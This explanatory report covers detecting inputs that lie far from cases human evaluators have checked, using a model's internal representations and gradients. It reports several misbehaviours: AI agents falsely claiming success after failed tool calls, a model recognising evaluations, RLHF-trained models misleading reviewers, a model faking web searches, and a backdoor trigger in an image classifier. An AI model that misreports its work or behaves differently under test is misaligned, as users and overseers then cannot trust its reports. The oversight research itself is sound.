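# Using a model's own measure of similarity to find inputs that need closer human review

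## The problem and the ideas it rests on

A deployed AI system answers far more requests than people can check. Evaluators judge a sample of its outputs before release and may read more afterwards. The rest go to users on the assumption that the system behaves as it did in the cases evaluators read. That assumption is weakest for inputs unlike any the evaluators saw, so it would help to find those inputs and send them to a person. This requires a measure of how similar two inputs are, which can come from the model itself. One such measure compares the numbers the model computes while answering each input. Another is how much a change to the model that alters its answer to one input also alters its answer to the other.

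*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an assistant that manages a to-do list. The assistant can run commands in other software, known as function calls or tool calls. Its safety monitor is a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to judge whether a conversation is safe. In all of those examples, the function calls worked and the conversations were labelled "safe". In deployment, a call to create a task returns an error, but the assistant replies that it has added "buy groceries" to the list. The monitor passes this conversation because every function call in its training examples was harmless. An evaluator who had read only those examples would have had no better grounds for predicting the false report.

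Real agents often claim success on tasks they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent whose closing message confirms a changed reservation and a $686 refund, while the database has no record of it. Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Of those that failed, 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks ended with a claim of success. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the result independently.

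The false reports cluster in certain kinds of input, which matters to anyone deciding what to check. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a clearly visible tool failure and collected their replies. Under ordinary instructions, 22.8% of the replies claimed a success that had not happened, ranging from 6.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 34.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. But in the first three models they tested, the rate was near zero when the user's request was neutral and 85.0% when the request forced a choice. (The tasks also differed, so the wording may not be the whole cause.) *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also finds clustering, with agents honestly reporting failures they are notified of and fabricating mostly when nothing in the input declares the failure. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) includes one such undeclared failure, in which the call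 succeeds and returns well-formed data with the wrong content.

So an evaluator could check successful calls and a batch of failed calls under neutral requests, find no problems, and still miss the cases that go wrong. The category "a tool call failed" makes sense to a person, but it may not be the right one for deciding what still needs checking. That depends on which situations the model handles in the same way.

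### Some vocabulary

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. For a language model, the input list encodes text, and the output list gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The calculation runs through a series of layers, and its result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has billions of them. The list of numbers that an internal layer produces for an input is called a representation of that input.

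Training sets the model's parameters. For each example, the training program computes a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the wanted one. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. Gradients remain informative after training, because if two inputs have gradients that point the same way, a small step that changes the model's behaviour on one will also change it on the other.

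A distribution is the pattern of how often each kind of input appears in a data source. Distribution shift is a change in that pattern between the data developers trained or tested on and the data that arrive in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where inputs look different but keep their correct labels (cartoons of cats in place of photographs), from semantic shift, where new classes appear and the model has no correct label to give (an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs). An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different distribution than a reference, which must be named for the term to be meaningful. The failed to-do call is OOD relative to the conversations used to train the guard model, but not necessarily relative to the vast body of text used to first train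 the underlying language model.

Detectors usually give each input a score and flag everything above a threshold. Recall is the share of target cases flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary cases flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both, so the two need to be reported together. In MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark built by Feng and colleagues, the threshold is set to flag 1% of safe, familiar conversations. At that setting, a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, had a recall of 90.8% on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. On conversations like the to-do example, its recall was 0.6%, and none of the methods Feng and colleagues tried reached 20%.

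AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds as the probability that it scores a random target case above a random ordinary one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the detector tends to score ordinary cases higher. Advani had other language models judge whether the agent had succeeded in the customer-service conversations. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, because confident closing language swayed the judges whether or not anything had happened in the database.

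### The case for the model's own measure

Training data determine a model's behaviour only on the inputs they contain. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that infinitely many functions fit the same data but differ on other inputs. Which one a model learns depends on the architecture, the training procedure and much else. Checking has the same limit, because finding that a model behaves well on one input is evidence about another only to the extent that the model handles both by the same means.

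Comparing raw inputs doesn't show whether a model treats them alike, because the comparison ignores the function the model learned. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) notes that the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images can change a great deal after a small shift or rotation that people barely notice, and that it doesn't indicate whether both images show the same kind of object. Comparing text word by word has the same problem. The logs of a successful call and a failed one may differ in a single word, while an English request and its Swahili translation share almost no words.

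Evaluators cannot rely only on their own sense of which inputs are similar. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements in which a person saw how a language model had answered one question and then estimated its chances on another. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them, because a short interaction had left people overconfident. A model that handles arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus would surprise almost anyone. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports a related gap. People readily transferred a made-up verb between active and passive sentences without attaching any meaning to it, whereas language models, to the extent that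 they generalised, relied on similarity of meaning.

Charpiat and colleagues propose a definition that starts from the network. Take two inputs, A and B, and a network whose output is a single number f. Adjust the parameters just enough to move the output on A by a small amount ε, along the gradient of f at A. To a first approximation the output on B then moves by ε times

$$k(A,B)=\frac{\nabla f(A)\cdot\nabla f(B)}{\lVert\nabla f(A)\rVert^{2}}$$

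where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If k is near zero, the network's behaviour on A can change while its behaviour on B stays put, and a check on A is weak evidence about B. If k is high, any attempt to move one output drags the other along. Comparing the two outputs directly would be simpler, but, as Charpiat and colleagues observe, a network can reach the same output for different reasons. They also object to borrowing the representations of a second, standard network, a common practice with images, since the result then describes that other network.

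There is some evidence that such measures pick up real structure. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) studied a small network that had learned addition and division modulo 97. They varied its parameters slightly many times and recorded which inputs' losses rose and fell together. Losses moved together for inputs from the same task, while the covariance between tasks was close to zero. This is an easy test, because the tasks used separate symbols and a comparison of the raw text would have split them too. The stronger evidence is a small third cluster that the measure set apart, the divisions of zero, for which the answer is always zero.

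A model may also learn to group inputs in a way nobody would guess. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, mentions image classifiers that rely on background or lighting, and suggests checking for this by tracing a prediction back to the training examples that drive it.

Raw text is still useful. Advani's simple classifiers, based on counts of words and word pairs, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on customer-service tasks absent from their training data, well above the language-model judges. But they learned from labelled false successes, and the hard cases here are failures that nobody has labelled yet. Measures from the model also have weaknesses. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found in *Under the Influence* that the training examples with the highest influence scores are relevant on average but do not always have the property in question. The argument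 for model-induced similarity is a reason to try it, but testing is needed to show whether it finds the right inputs.

The candidate similarity measures fall into three families. Representation distances compare an internal layer's outputs for a new input with its outputs for inputs that evaluators have checked. A kernel takes two inputs and returns a similarity equal to an inner product (the multiply-and-add operation above) in some space of features. Influence scores estimate how much the model's behaviour on one input depends on another, through the parameters both use. The main alternative is the density-based detector, which estimates how probable an input is under a reference distribution and flags improbable inputs. The three families overlap. The symmetric form of Charpiat and colleagues' measure is a kernel built from gradients, and influence scores also use gradients.

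### Unusual, wrong or unchecked

Researchers in this area often conflate three questions about a new input: whether it is unusual, whether the model's output for it is likely to be wrong, and whether anyone has checked a similar case.

An unusual input doesn't always lead to a bad answer. MOOD includes harmless conversations translated into Swahili, which are very unusual compared with English training data. A guard model combined with a density-based detector flagged 98.4% of them, although the answers were fine. Models can also make mistakes on ordinary inputs, and they can be confident about strange ones. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cars and trucks that confidently labels a dog a truck because the dog happens to share a feature that separates trucks from cars. The classifier's confidence reflects how strongly it favors one of its labels over the other, and its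 training didn't require it to learn what distinguishes dogs from both. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) measured several properties across more than 500 models, including accuracy on familiar data, calibration (whether the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate) and detection of OOD inputs. It found these properties largely independent, so a good result on one is a poor guide to the rest.

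This report is about whether anyone has checked a case similar to a given input, which depends on the evaluators as much as on the model. Tool calls time out every day, so a detector that used production traffic as its reference would rate a failed call as ordinary even if no evaluator had ever read one. Its reference should be the checked set, which consists of the inputs on which evaluators have examined and judged the model's output. Training data can't replace this set, because a model learns from a lot of text that nobody has assessed in this way. The problem resembles epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data near an input and shrinks as more data arrive, except that here the missing data are people's verdicts.

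A few verdicts can prevent many false alarms. When Feng and colleagues added 20 of the harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, the share of such conversations it flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on the real failures stayed at 44.8%.

A correct output may still need review. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, describe an image classifier that can output "airplane" because of the features of an airplane or because of a small checkerboard pattern that an attacker has taught it to associate with that label. A reviewer who looks only at the label cannot tell which. To answer the question "can any trusted sample explain this behavior?", the paper's method measures whether the model's behaviour on a new input depends on the same parameters as its behaviour on a trusted set.

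If a new input is close to one on which evaluators judged the model's output to be bad, that is a reason to expect another bad output. A monitoring system can use this only if someone stored the evaluators' verdict with the earlier input.

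## Recording what evaluators have checked

A similarity score compares a new input with a set of reference inputs, so its meaning depends on what is in that set. A review system could use at least five kinds of reference set, and a large distance means something different for each.

| Reference set | What a large distance means | Did people judge the model's outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, the text from which the model first learned | The model had little relevant text to learn from | No |
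| Fine-tuning data, a smaller set that adapts the model to a task | The input lies outside the task | Rarely, though people may have written the example answers |
| Preference labels, records of which of two outputs a person preferred | Nobody compared outputs for a similar request | Yes, but only against each other, and often for an earlier version |
| Evaluation prompts | No test resembles the input | Sometimes, though automatic graders often do it |
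| Audited deployment cases | No auditor has read a similar real case | Yes |

Audited deployment cases come closest to what a reviewer needs to know. But each one takes a person's time, so most systems will have to combine them with evaluation prompts.

### Training data as a reference

Research on OOD inputs usually measures distance from training data. For a large language model, that distance is hard even to define. *LMD3* (2024) compared test questions with a public pretraining corpus cut into about 3.5 billion pieces, and counted any text not taken from the corpus as OOD. Under that definition, nearly everything a user types is OOD, even if evaluators have read a thousand requests like it. Outsiders often can't make the comparison because, as *LUNA* (2023) notes, the training data are inaccessible or too large to explore. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) created a clear case of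 OOD input by using a small model trained from scratch on computer-written stories free of typing errors, so that any typing error would be new to it.

Distance from pretraining data is still a clue to where a model is weak. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tested AI-assisted social science with and without human checkpoints. The checkpoints improved reliability most on a historical dataset that rarely appears in public literature, although the study did not measure distance directly. But a model can also be weak in areas that evaluators have tested thoroughly, or on inputs that resemble its pretraining text. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a model may look robust because a benchmark resembles that text, and then fail when the goals or the interaction protocol change. The failed to-do call could be such a case, since it may not differ noticeably from pretraining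 text.

Fine-tuning data provide a narrower reference. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares a fine-tuned model, which represents the task, with the original model, which represents all other text. This suits a system that must reject off-topic requests. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) also finds that out-of-distribution inputs are much easier to define for a specific task than for a language model in general. But the failed to-do call is on topic, so this comparison would probably not flag it.

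A person who gives a preference label has at least looked at the outputs. But the label records only that one output seemed better than another, and both may have been wrong.

### How far evaluation prompts are from real use

Evaluation prompts are the easiest records to obtain, but they can look very different from what users send. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Using weighted word counts, similarity was 0.18 within the benchmarks and 0.057 between the benchmarks and the user queries. Using a small neural network that turns sentences into lists of numbers, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055.

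Both measures come from outside the models under test, so they show that the texts differ but not that any model handles them differently. The user queries were also mostly ordinary, so a benchmark of harmful requests could be far from them and still be close to what real attackers send. Kaur did not measure the distance between the benchmark and real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would make this possible.

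In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of transcripts of its own work came from an evaluation. It answered yes for at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of conventional evaluation, and for 5.38% of those from production. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognize a test may behave differently in it, so this result matters to anyone relying on the checks, even though it isn't a measure of distance.

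*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) looks for gaps in evaluation prompts using the model's own representations. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each representation as a short list of active "concepts" from a dictionary of thousands. Each concept's score is its total activation across a benchmark, divided by the average total for all concepts. A score of 1 is average for that benchmark, and a score near 0 means that the benchmark hardly touches the concept.

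For Llama 3.1 8B, a suite of ten benchmarks lacked 314 concepts, including an assistant explaining its limitations or why it needs more information. A good agent would need to do something similar after a failed tool call. Bohacek and colleagues avoid outside embeddings (lists of numbers from a separate model) for the same reason as Charpiat and colleagues. But the choice of model may matter less for broad themes, since an autoencoder built for Gemma 2 2B gave similar ones. The method also can't detect that a concept is missing if the autoencoder doesn't represent it.

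Counting prompts can overstate how much evaluators have covered. Test writers often write many variants of one template, and the model tends to pass or fail them together. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, 500 prompts provide about as much information as 147 independent ones.

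### When a trigger is rare in tests

Evaluators can also run many tests and still miss a situation that is rare in testing but common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and then sold to someone in a snowy region. Srivastava examines how well an evaluator who sees only outputs can estimate the car's average loss in deployment.

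Suppose a triggering condition such as snow appears in a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of deployment inputs. An unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except when the condition is present, when its average loss is higher by L. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of m random tests contains the trigger, and the evaluator then has no way to tell which model is under test. The two models' deployment losses differ by at least δL. Any single estimate is off by at least half of that for one of them, and the evaluator has an even chance of facing that one. So for at least one of the models, the expected error is at least

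$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose snow appears in one test in a thousand but on half of the owner's trips, and the car always fails in snow and never otherwise. After 500 tests, the bound is still about 7.6 percentage points. The evaluator needs about 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one in snow.

Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help in the worst case. Srivastava proves this by scattering the triggering inputs at random, so that they form no cluster. A similarity score would also struggle with such a model, because it depends on bad cases resembling one another. But Srivastava's theorems describe worst cases and don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way, and the false success reports described earlier do cluster.

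Evaluators can also get around the limit if they have access to the model's internals. If a probe (a detector that reads the model's internal state) identifies the trigger better than chance, they can estimate the risk from a sample of deployment inputs. Srivastava derives a sample size proportional to 1/γ², where γ is the share of triggering inputs the probe flags minus the share of other inputs it flags.

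### Drawing cases from deployment

A more direct remedy is to take the cases from real use. Because a new model has no users yet, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, including false claims about tools, to forecast the rates after release. The researchers later ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

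The simulation was good at predicting large changes. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between versions, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Predictions based on OpenAI's standard prompts, which were chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7 of 13 (54%). Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, partly because many rates barely changed.

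The accuracy of the simulation's forecasts varied widely, as two forecasts about tools show. Misstated or invented tool results rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, close to the predicted 198.2. "Calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the predicted 1.7. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, including how tools behaved. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

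Outsiders can try the same method with public conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. Very rare failures won't show up in either source, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million.

Simulated cases can supply most of the inputs for a checked set, but automatic grading alone doesn't count as checking. People still have to read at least a sample and record what they find.

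Some important cases, such as a research assistant with an opportunity to sabotage safety work, have no counterpart in real use. For these, it helps to separate an unusual task from an unrealistic environment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took tasks from their own institute's use of the coding assistant Claude Code and ran them in a simulated environment. The best model distinguished these sessions from real ones with 62% accuracy, and most models did worse than chance. Sabotage tasks in the same environment still looked more like tests than real sessions did. A high-stakes task may therefore keep looking like a test even if better simulation makes its environment realistic.

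### Cases that people checked badly

Oversight can be weak because nobody checked a similar case, or because somebody checked one and couldn't judge it. Distance to the checked set reveals only the first problem. If an evaluator approved a bad output, new inputs similar to the one that produced it will be close to an approved case and look safe.

For example, an evaluator who read only the closing message from Advani's airline agent would approve the conversation, including the false refund. The next false refund would closely resemble an approved case, so the monitoring system would be less likely to send it to a person than if nobody had checked the first one.

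*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes two ways an evaluator's judgement can fail. First, the evaluator may see only part of what happened. In one early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Second, the evaluator may see everything but lack the skill to judge it, as with a difficult mathematical proof.

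Training on people's judgements can make this worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Evaluators typically had three to ten minutes to judge each output. RLHF made the outputs more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1% in question answering and 18.3% in programming.

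Even experts miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of them and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. In the controlled trials of scientific peer review cited by *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers found between a quarter and a third of inserted errors.

Reviewers do especially badly when they see an AI system's answer first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*,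 and a second opinion would often be most valuable in those cases.

### Weighting each check by its reliability

A system can allow for reviewers' mistakes by weighting each check. Let c be the share of bad outputs that a reviewer catches, and f the share of good outputs they wrongly flag. By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that the output is bad by (1 − c)/(1 − f). For the experts in *EduPanel*, this factor is 0.56/0.90, or about 0.62. If 20% of outputs were bad before review, about 13% of those the experts approved would still be bad.

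A natural weight is r = c − f, which is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who flags good and bad outputs equally often. This is Srivastava's γ applied to a person. For the *EduPanel* experts, r is 0.34. By Srivastava's formula, estimating a failure rate equally well would take almost nine times as many cases with a probe of that quality as with a perfect one.

The weight can then reduce the similarity to each approved case. If s(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between a new input x and approved case i, on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple measure of how well checks cover x is

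$$C(x)=\max_i \; r_i\, s(x,x_i)$$

Suppose a new refund request has a similarity of 0.9 to a case whose reviewer saw only the agent's closing message (r = 0.1), and 0.6 to a case whose reviewer also saw the database (r = 0.9). The products are 0.09 and 0.54, so the less similar case provides more assurance. The formula uses the largest product rather than their sum, so that 25 variants of one template don't count as 25 separate checks. It excludes cases that reviewers judged bad, because resembling one of them is itself a reason for review. The formula is only a starting point, and builders should compare it with unweighted similarity on cases where they know the answer.

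The difficulty is estimating c and f, and job titles are a poor guide. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people can tell singular from plural "they". Online workers who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5%, non-experts from the same platform scored 69.0%, and local students with relevant training scored 80.8%. A better method is to mix cases with known answers into the review queue and count how many each reviewer gets right.

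The estimates should also depend on what the reviewer could see. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI reviewer check financial summaries, some of which contained one planted error. When the reviewer could look up only one line of a company's accounts, it caught about a third of the errors. The same reviewer's checks should therefore be weighted differently depending on how much evidence it had.

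Agreement between reviewers helps only if their mistakes are independent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that made the same mistakes so often that their votes were worth about two independent ones. AI reviewers may also agree more with non-experts than with experts, as language models did in a study that *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites.

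### What to store

A useful record has to let someone else reconstruct the check and decide how much it is worth.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Input | The whole conversation up to the output, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), available tools and their results |
| Source | Real traffic, simulation or written test, with the template if there is one |
| Output | Every output generated for the input, including any that nobody judged |
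| Verdict | Good, bad or unable to judge, with the reason and any later correction |
| Reviewer | A person or a named AI model, with measured catch and false-alarm rates for this kind of case |
| Evidence | What the reviewer saw, time spent, and whether an AI verdict was visible first |
| Agreement | Other reviewers' verdicts, and whether they judged independently |
| Model version | Exact model, settings, date and system prompt version |
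| Expiry | The changes that make the verdict out of date |

Reviewers need an "unable to judge" option, or they will approve cases they don't understand. Storing every output matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which evaluators generated five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four of the prompts. The report doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received one.

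*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) is a good model for recording corrections and how independent the verdicts were. A second annotator mistyped three verdicts. The paper records the corrections and reports agreement before and after them (0.791 and 0.921, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It also gives less weight to the first author's verdicts and discloses that, in one part of the study, the case labels accidentally contained the right answers.

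A verdict applies to the version of the model that produced the output. When misstated and invented tool results tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, old approvals of tool reports became much weaker evidence. A new version also computes different representations and gradients, so every stored similarity needs recomputing even if the outputs stay the same. Changes to the system prompt or tools can matter too. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one version's deployment than between versions, possibly in part because OpenAI updated the system prompt.

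An entry should therefore expire when the model, system prompt or relevant tools change. The developer can still run the input through the new version and have an automatic judge compare the new output with the old one. If they match in substance, the verdict can carry over at a reduced weight until a person confirms it. If they differ, the developer should remove the case from the checked set until someone reviews it again. Reviewers can start with the entries that are most often the closest match for incoming requests, since a mistake in one of those would affect the most users.

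## Measuring distance between internal representations

A developer can run a set of checked inputs through the model, save the representation that one layer produces for each, and measure how far each new request's representation is from the saved ones. Later layers work from these representations, so they will usually process two inputs similarly if their representations are nearly the same.

*Prediction Confidence from Neighbors* (Philipsen and Moeslund, 2020) is an early demonstration. Philipsen and Moeslund were automating slaughterhouse work, where mistakes are expensive, and wanted the system to refer unfamiliar inputs to a person. Their network compressed three-dimensional scans and then reconstructed them. The further a new scan lay from its nearest training example, the worse the reconstruction tended to be. They compare the method to the way a doctor looks up similar images from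 confirmed cases. But their evidence is a plot for one network, and their reference set was training data rather than a checked set.

### The procedure

A language model splits text into tokens (words or word fragments), and each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. The developer has to turn these into one vector per input.

1. Choose a layer. Later layers tend to represent more abstract features of the input.
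2. Choose the tokens. Common choices are the last token of the prompt and all of its tokens. The tokens of the model's reply are another option.
3. If there is more than one token, pool their vectors into one, usually by averaging.
4. Normalise the result by dividing it by its own length, so that only its direction matters. This step is optional.
5. Store the vector for every checked input, next to the evaluators' verdict.
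6. Process each new input in the same way and compute its distance from the stored vectors.

The choice of tokens also determines what the distance measures. A vector from the end of the prompt shows whether evaluators have checked a similar situation, and it is available before the model replies. A vector from the end of the reply also reflects what the model did. In the to-do example, the prompt vector could reveal that nobody had checked a case where a call failed, and the reply vector could reveal that nobody had checked a case where the model falsely reported success.

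### Three ways to compute the distance

Write z for the new input's vector and zᵢ for a stored one. Cosine distance depends on the angle between them:

$$d_{\cos}(z,z_i)=1-\frac{z\cdot z_i}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Using it means assuming that a vector's length carries no useful information and that a given angle matters equally in every direction.

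A second score is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance to the k-th closest stored vector, z₍ₖ₎:

$$r_k(z)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) applies this score to normalised vectors. The squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors is exactly twice their cosine distance, so both measures rank neighbours in the same order. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the stored data, but it treats a given distance as meaning the same thing everywhere, even where the stored vectors are sparse.

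The third score, Mahalanobis distance, became a standard tool for this purpose after *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). It measures how far z lies from the mean μ of the stored vectors, relative to how much they vary in that direction:

$$d_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Many papers omit the square root, which doesn't change the ranking. The formula suits data that form a single bell-shaped cloud, for which the distance also corresponds to a probability density.

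Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The stored vectors have a mean of (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no covariance. Mahalanobis distance then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

| New input | Euclidean distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 |

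Mahalanobis distance reverses the order. The checked inputs often differ in their first number but hardly ever in their second, so a change in the second is more surprising. This ranks the right case first if the second number records whether a tool call failed, but it will waste reviewers' time if that number records something irrelevant that the checked inputs happen to share.

Measuring distance from a single mean can also miss a gap between checked cases. If half the checked cases lie at (−3, 0) and half at (3, 0), the mean is (0, 0). A new input at (0, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although the nearest checked case is 3 units away.

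For a checked set, nearest-neighbour search has a practical advantage over Mahalanobis distance, which returns only a number. The search returns specific cases, so a system can retrieve their verdicts and weight each one by its reviewer's reliability. Cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero, can serve as s in the coverage formula above. The choice of k still needs care, because with k = 1 a single approved case can make an input look covered. A larger k requires more cases, but 25 variants of one template would be enough to satisfy k = 10.

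### Estimating variation from few cases

Mahalanobis distance needs a covariance matrix, which has to be estimated from a small set of checked cases. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token. With 500 checked cases, the measured variance is exactly zero in at least 3,597 directions, so the formula would have to divide by zero.

Variances close to zero are also a problem because they turn small deviations into large distances. If the second variance in the example were by chance 0.0025 instead of 0.25, a point at (0, 0.15) would have a distance of 3. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, therefore discard the directions with the least variance and keep enough of the others to account for 95% or 99% of the total variance. They tested this on three large image models and four datasets, comparing average detection performance on similar and dissimilar unfamiliar images.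 Their version beat both Euclidean and ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) also simplifies the matrix, but by ignoring covariances and keeping a separate variance for each number. Min, Pham and Sun report that the most revealing anomalies appear in the numbers that vary least, which are similar to what Bolluyt and Comaniciu discard. The two papers studied different models and inputs, so both could be right. A developer should try both methods before trusting either.

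### Class means and normalisation

Classifiers can avoid the problem of the misleading mean because their training data carry class labels. The 2018 method computes a mean for each class and measures an input's distance to the closest one, using a covariance matrix shared by all classes. This assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) shows that many image classifiers violate this assumption. If it held, vectors within a class would have nearly the same length, because random variation in a thousand dimensions mostly averages out. In practice, lengths vary widely within and between classes, and inputs with short vectors get small distances whether they are familiar or not. For example, plain single-colour images activate the network only weakly, so they can be mistaken for familiar inputs.

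The remedy is to normalise every vector before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distance. Müller and Hein tested this on 44 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using five sets of unfamiliar images. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of familiar images, then measured the share of unfamiliar images that the detector missed. (Papers on OOD detection often call this share the false positive rate, because they treat familiar inputs as the positives.) Normalisation cut the average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9%. For SwinV2-B, the miss rate on a cleaned test set fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

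Normalisation didn't help three of the 44 models. Two of these came from a training recipe that already produced vectors without the length problem that normalisation corrects, and for one of them the miss rate rose from 25.7% to 28.3%. A developer can check for this problem by plotting the lengths of the stored vectors, which requires no unfamiliar examples.

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) refines the score by adding the variance of an image's distances to all the class means. Kim and Yoon observed that a familiar image is usually close to one class and far from the rest, while an unfamiliar image is moderately far from all of them. The results below are for ImageNet, averaged over three networks and five sets of unfamiliar images.

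| Score | AUROC | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.834 | 63.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.802 | 62.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.878 | 47.4% |
| MahaVar | 0.886 | 44.7% |

Most of the gain comes from normalisation. The variance term adds a little, but on its own it reached an AUROC of only 0.60. Its weight also needs tuning, and Kim and Yoon tuned it on validation data that included unfamiliar images. Someone looking for unseen kinds of failure may have no suitable data for this. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, nearest neighbours had the higher AUROC, 0.918 against 0.911.

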